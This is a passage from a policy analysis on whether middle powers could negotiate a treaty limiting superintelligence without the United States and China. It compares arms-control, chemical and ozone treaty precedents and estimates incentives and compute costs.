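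Campaigners have long suggested leaving the consensus forum. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. It had described two other routes in 2022. Willing governments could write a treaty on their own, as they did on landmines, or use the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, as it did on nuclear weapons. Either route would probably produce a stronger text sooner, but without several of the countries that make the weapons.

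Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also led the nuclear ban, so they have experience negotiating without the great powers. Of the seven countries that made the October proposal, only Ireland was among the original signatories of the September call on frontier AI. Brazil and Mexico together have about 340 million people, roughly two-fifths of the population the middle-power agreement needs. People who want a superintelligence treaty might do well to recruit governments that have negotiated without the great powers, as well as those already worried about frontier AI.

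### Why superintelligence is a harder case

Countries outside these treaties changed their behavior most when they had little need for the weapon. Advanced armies could do without anti-personnel mines, and many countries outside the treaty stopped making or exporting them. They were less willing to give up cluster munitions and brought them back when ordinary shells ran short. Nuclear-armed states think their nuclear weapons are essential to survival, and their usable arsenals have grown since the ban. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent military supremacy would value it at least as highly as nuclear weapons.

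The harms also add up differently. If countries that lay 80% of the world's mines stop, and nobody else changes, people suffer roughly 80% fewer new injuries. Suppose instead that two superpowers each have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe with superintelligence and eight middle powers each have a 1% chance. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is

1 − 0.7² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 55%.

If all eight middle powers stop, it falls only to

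1 − 0.7² = 51%.

Most of the danger would remain even though four-fifths of the countries had kept their promise. The figures are invented, but with any realistic figures, most of the risk would be in the United States and China.

Superintelligence would also be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Campaigners against landmines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs. No superintelligent system has yet hurt anyone, and a training run looks like any other work in a data centre. The companies that might build such a system also sell products that people like. A severe accident could change this quickly, though perhaps only after somebody had built a system too dangerous to stop.

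AI companies may be more vulnerable to stigma than nuclear arsenals in one respect. Governments pay for warheads with taxes, while AI companies need private investors, customers and a small number of researchers who could easily find other jobs. If a treaty made work on superintelligence disreputable, some researchers might refuse to do it, and pension funds might sell their shares in these companies. Textron's decision shows that such pressure can affect a company whose government has not signed. But cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business, whereas making models more capable is central to what the leading AI companies do.

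The departures from the landmine treaty may be the most worrying precedent. Estonia, Latvia and Finland left it because they feared Russia, and all three signed the September call for human control of AI. They would not leave an AI treaty to build superintelligence, since they could not build it anyway, but they might well leave to get the best American military AI if they thought Russia or China had something similar. A treaty would force this choice on them only if it banned the use of foreign models as well as development.

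Growing danger could also keep countries in such a treaty. Mines protect the army that lays them, so a frightened government may want more of them. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten even the country that built it, so governments that fear loss of control should want restraint more as the danger grows. Governments that mainly fear a rival will want the technology more, and in eastern Europe fear of a rival has usually been the stronger motive.

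### What a ready text could do

Defenders of a treaty without the superpowers can reply that its first members do not need to stop the race alone. They can write the rules, show that inspections work, and have a treaty ready if the United States and China change their minds. Treaties do attract latecomers. All five nuclear powers accepted the Tlatelolco promise after Latin American states had acted first, and Brazil and Argentina gave up their ambiguous position after more than twenty years.

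Creating a treaty from nothing would take time, as the table shows. The table counts from the first formal proposal or mandate, and for Tlatelolco it gives the date the treaty took effect for its first members.

| Treaty | Months until states could sign | Months until it took effect | Did the United States or China join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (1967) | 46 | 60 | Both later ratified its protocol for nuclear powers |
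| Landmines (1997) | 14 | 29 | No |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | 21 | 41 | No |
| Nuclear ban (2017) | 9 | 49 | No |

The landmine treaty took effect fastest, in 29 months. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI computing capacity would increase about eighteenfold in that time. Governments that began negotiating only after a frightening accident might finish too late, so a text they could sign within weeks would be valuable.

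Scher and colleagues have already published a draft treaty, so a coalition is not needed to write one. Its members could instead contribute trained inspectors, agreed methods of counting chips, and several years' evidence of what goes wrong. An inspector who had learned to check a data centre in Norway could not prove what was happening in Nevada, but would know what to ask for. This preparation would be useful even if no member could build superintelligence.

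Most states that joined these treaties late did so once joining required them to give up little. The nuclear powers had no plans to attack Latin America with nuclear weapons, and Brazil and Argentina had new governments that no longer saw each other as likely enemies. Finland and Poland joined the landmine treaty in 2012, when Europe seemed safe, and left after it stopped seeming so. An existing treaty may therefore help a superpower that has already decided to stop developing superintelligence, but there is little evidence that it would persuade one to stop.

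A superpower may also be reluctant to join a treaty that others wrote. In 1997 the United States objected to particular terms of the landmine treaty, and the other governments chose a ban without exceptions over American membership. The Treaty of Tlatelolco avoided this problem with its separate protocol for nuclear powers. A superintelligence treaty could do the same by binding its members to the full limits and offering the United States and China a shorter document. At first, this might ask them to give notice of very large training runs and promise not to use advanced AI to coerce the members. They could accept stricter terms later.

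Either superpower could sign such a document without slowing down. It would give middle powers some information and perhaps some protection against coercion, but would not protect them from a system its owner could not control.

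## Treaties that rewarded members and penalised outsiders

Nearly every country, including the most powerful ones, has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. These treaties gave governments material reasons to join, such as technology, money, security and continued trade, rather than relying mostly on stigma as the campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons did. A coalition of middle powers could try to offer similar incentives, but it would have to do so without the countries that supplied most of them for these treaties.

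### What countries got for giving up the bomb

The NPT opened for signature in 1968. It lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by the start of 1967 keep them: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire any, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they have a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards eliminating their own arsenals, as *The Nuclear Club* describes.

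Civilian nuclear help gave countries less reason to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because outsiders could get it too. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and fuel-making technology, although Brazil had refused to sign the treaty. The main suppliers did not agree until 1992 to stop selling reactors to countries that kept some of their nuclear work away from inspectors, and in 2008 they made an exception for India. Civilian help could also bring a country closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

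Assurance about rivals was probably worth more to members. Many governments were happy to do without nuclear weapons if their neighbours did too, but they wanted to know if a neighbour cheated. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that inspections made cheating harder and helped to expose programmes in North Korea and Iran. Inspections failed badly in Iraq, where coalition forces discovered in 1991 that the government had a complete bomb design and might have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA then began looking for hidden sites as well as checking declared ones.

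Middle powers could give each other the same assurance about their data centres, but most would worry far more about American and Chinese laboratories.

### Pressure from both superpowers

IAEA inspectors can report a violation but cannot punish it. Punishment depends on the political will of other governments, according to a paper published by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments mattered most.

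Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty worked because the two superpowers enforced it together. Most governments preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, even if that meant having no bomb themselves, so they would comply as long as they expected others to. A few wanted a bomb regardless, and somebody had to coerce them. A superpower that did this alone risked losing an ally to its rival, which might offer the ally protection or nuclear help. Each would therefore restrain its own allies only if the other did the same.

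The cost of enforcement can be put simply. Let *k* be the number of countries that need coercing, *e* the cost of coercing each one, and *B* the value of the treaty to each superpower. If the two share the work equally, enforcement is worthwhile for both when

k × e / 2 < B.

The treaty was affordable because *k*, the number of countries that needed coercing, was small. A middle-power coalition would also have a small *k*, since it would need to coerce only the United States and China, but *e* would be enormous.

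Soviet officials told the United States in August 1977 that their satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and both governments put pressure on South Africa, which cancelled the test. In the same decade, the United States used its military protection of South Korea and Taiwan to make them stop working on nuclear weapons.

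Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman think that France and China became more troublesome allies once they had the bomb, which persuaded Washington and Moscow to stop others from getting it. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti replied that the Soviet government mainly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted a stable Europe once each could destroy the other. Both superpowers relaxed their opposition to proliferation when it suited them. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear-armed India might be a counterweight to China.

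Superpower collusion did not bring in every country either. France and China joined only in 1992, although the treaty had always allowed them to keep their weapons. CSIS notes that Argentina and Brazil also joined after the Cold War, so a deal between two superpowers cannot fully explain the treaty's success. *A subtle call to greatness* instead credits American dominance in the early 1990s, which let Washington press reluctant countries harder and get the treaty extended indefinitely in 1995. American pressure may be less effective in future. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that US policy against the spread of nuclear weapons is already losing its effect.

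In all these accounts, very powerful states restrained weaker ones and kept their own weapons. Middle powers would be trying to restrain states stronger than themselves. If the United States and China colluded over AI, they might find it easiest to stop everyone else from building superintelligence while keeping their own laboratories open.

Middle powers enforced nuclear limits in 2025 using a rule the great powers had already accepted. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. Russia and China objected but could not veto the return of the sanctions, and Iran threatened to leave the NPT. An AI treaty could include a similar rule, though the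 superpowers would first have to agree to it.

### Whether membership made a difference

Few countries have nuclear weapons, but the NPT may not be the reason, since many of its members might never have wanted them. Treaties attract states that would have behaved the same way anyway, which makes their effects hard to measure. Kelley found the same difficulty with the International Criminal Court.

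Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) made the best-known attempt to separate the two explanations. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, they treated each country in each year as one observation and estimated how likely that country was to have ratified the treaty, given its other characteristics. They then paired members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

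In any given year, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing them and a member a 1.14% chance. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, the probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50% for a non-member, and

1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11% for a member.

This is a large difference, but the pairs may be less similar than they look, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But of the 13 statistical studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant effect.

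The NPT probably reduced proliferation, though nobody can say precisely by how much. Estimates of the reduction also can't show what members' promises would have achieved alone, because two superpowers were helping to enforce them.

### Chemical weapons and the American deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful precedent, because enough other countries ratified it to bring it into force without the United States or China. It needed 65 ratifications and got the last of them in October 1996, so it was due to take effect on 29 April 1997. Six days before that date, the United States, China and Russia had still not ratified it. According to figures quoted in the Congressional Record (1997), those three countries held 99% of the world's known chemical weapons.

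The convention bars members from helping anyone acquire chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses. It therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different limits on trade. The table is based on Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Schedule | Example | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Sarin | Forbidden from the start |
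| 2: ingredients with modest commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, for dyeing textiles | Forbidden since April 2000; allowed before that with a certificate of use |
| 3: ingredients that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, for making plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use and no resale |

If the United States had stayed out, these rules would have hurt its companies. One senator put the likely loss at $600 million a year, as did Secretary of State Madeleine Albright in remarks published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. She added that Americans would have no seat on the governing body and could not serve as inspectors. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* opposed ratification but accepted that American exporters would face stricter limits without it. Another Heritage paper, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1997),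 dismissed the April deadline as artificial.

The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and the United States and China both ratified it the next day. Russia ratified it that November.

The trade limits probably affected when the United States ratified more than whether it did. The threatened loss of $600 million was only 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports. The United States had helped lead the negotiations, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the combatant commanders supported ratification, according to the Congressional Record. But the threatened loss gave a powerful industry a reason to lobby for the convention, and the deadline made it harder for opponents to delay the vote indefinitely.

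The convention now has 193 members. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that runs it, credit the trade limits with encouraging countries to join, but they do not test this claim. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, even though the United States now forbids sales of Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals to non-members (eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations). Syria joined in 2013 only after the United States threatened air strikes and Russia arranged a deal.

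A coalition could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules by immediately stopping sales of equipment for the largest training runs, restricting sales of general-purpose chips after three years, and allowing sales of harmless products with a certificate. American companies would then have time to lobby their government to join before the worst losses began. But chemical companies could support the convention because they did not depend on nerve gas for their income. AI companies make their money by making models more capable, so they would be more likely to lobby for retaliation.

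### How the ozone treaty reached every country

In the 1980s, factories used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in fridges, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members later agreed to phase them out. In 2009 the protocol became the first UN environmental treaty to include every country.

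The protocol forbade members to buy CFCs from non-members and, later, to sell CFCs to them. A further ban covered products that contained CFCs, such as fridges and car air conditioners. Members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' proposal to refuse goods made with AI would face the same difficulty.

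To take effect, the protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together used at least two-thirds of the world's CFCs. Scott Barrett, whose work on small coalitions came up earlier, argues that this rule and the trade ban reinforced each other. A simplified version of his reasoning starts with a country whose trade in CFCs and related products is worth *G*. A share *m* of that trade is with members, and joining costs *c*. If the country joins, it keeps its trade with members and pays the cost. If it stays out, it keeps only its trade with other outsiders. Joining pays when

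mG − c > (1 − m)G,

which simplifies to

m > 1/2 + c/(2G).

If joining costs a fifth as much as the trade is worth, a country should join once 60% of its trade is with members. Under the two-thirds rule, the protocol was past that point on its first day, at least for a country whose trade matched the world's pattern. Each new member then made staying out more expensive for the rest. Because so many countries joined, members hardly ever had to use the ban.

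Outsiders also had reason to believe the threat. The ban kept CFC factories from moving to countries outside the protocol and protected members' companies from cheaper competitors, so members would have gained from enforcing it. South Korea had been expanding its CFC industry, but it also exported fridges and cars, and it joined in 1992. Taiwan's disputed status kept it from joining, but it followed the rules anyway to avoid the ban. The protocol allows members to trade normally with an outsider that complies, and an AI treaty could use the same rule to solve part of the problem of Taiwan being unable to join.

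Poorer countries got more time and money. They had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion.

The United States, which used the most CFCs, had reason to cut them even without the trade ban. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost Americans $21 billion over the very long term and bring them benefits of about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted, or about $3.6 trillion with a global treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler later argued that many countries' early cuts were no more than they would have chosen in their own interest. The ban and the fund mattered most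 for countries with less to gain from cutting CFCs.

### Could a coalition without superpowers copy this?

If an AI treaty applied the two-thirds rule to computing power instead of CFCs, it could not take effect without the United States, where about 72% of computing power is located.

A trade ban would not initially favour the coalition either. If a country traded with all others in proportion to their GDP, it would keep only 29% of the affected trade by joining a coalition of the September signatories, the rest of the EU and India, but 71% by staying out. If the United States also joined, the coalition's share would be 55%, enough to make joining worthwhile if it costs less than a tenth of the value of the affected trade. Adding China would raise the share to 72%. The middle-power agreement could take effect when its members account for only 20% of world GDP, and at that point its trade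 ban would still give most countries a reason to stay out.

These are shares of trade as a whole, and the coalition would control a much larger share of the trade in chipmaking equipment. But that would give it leverage mainly over countries that make chips. Nigeria does not buy ASML's machines, so losing access to them would not persuade it to join, but it might well miss American AI.

For some purposes, superintelligence is also harder to replace than CFCs were. The chemical company DuPont, the largest CFC maker, could develop replacements and expected to sell them at higher prices, so a ban that also bound its competitors was good for part of its business. Consumers still had working fridges. An AI system below the treaty's ceiling would likewise be good enough for many tasks, but a government that wants permanent military supremacy has no safe substitute, and neither does a company whose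 investors expect it to automate most human work.

The largest economies also provided much of the money and nearly all the pressure that made these treaties work. Scholefield and colleagues cite a review by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce their rules. Scholefield's group thinks that trade limits could be a powerful incentive for other countries if the United States and China adopted them, and that an AI safety treaty would need both countries to be effective.

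### What members could offer each other

A coalition too small to punish outsiders could still reward its members. In the earlier example of ten middle powers, a members-only benefit worth more than 2.43 would bring in the seventh state, as would a penalty of that size. If the benefit was worth more than it cost to supply, it could also add to the founders' thin margin, which imposing a penalty could use up.

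Shared AI is the obvious candidate. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for a joint laboratory and for distributing AI resources to countries that are not at the frontier. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations, this would be surprisingly cheap. A thousand H100 chips running at half speed could finish the largest permitted training run in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 0.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.0 × 10⁶ seconds,

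or about 23 days. At 2025 prices the chips would cost around $31 million.

The shared model would probably be useful but not impressive. If training efficiency has tripled each year, 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 achieve about as much as 8 × 10²⁴ did in January 2025, which is roughly twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Members could have a reliable system for schools, clinics and tax offices, in their own languages and outside American control. But outsiders could download stronger Chinese models for free, so the shared model would attract members mainly if they trusted it more or got help using it.

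A higher computing limit would give members a better reward but weaken the treaty. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a much stronger model, and the chips, a hundred times as many, would cost about $3 billion, which rich members could afford. They would still have to buy most of them from Nvidia, under American export rules. A shared data centre would also raise the problem that India's reactor posed for the NPT, because equipment members supplied for peaceful work could help one of them break the treaty. Renting out computing time from a monitored site would be safer than giving each government its own chips.

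Poorer members might value money and training more than an AI model. A fund like the ozone treaty's could pay for electricity, data centres and teachers in Indonesia or Nigeria. Deciding how much each country was owed would be harder than it was for ozone. Engineers could work out what it cost to convert a fridge factory, but nobody can say how much a country would lose over twenty years by doing without the best AI.

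Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to take part in exchanges of protective equipment and information. Members of an AI treaty could similarly improve each other's security by sharing warnings of cyberattacks, repairing each other's systems, and jointly running AI tools that look for flaws in software. American senators who opposed the convention worried that sharing defences would also spread dangerous knowledge. That worry applies more strongly to AI, because a tool that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

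The coalition could not easily replace American military protection. West Germany, Japan and South Korea gave up the option of nuclear weapons while American troops and warheads defended them. Britain and France do not have the forces to take America's place in Asia.
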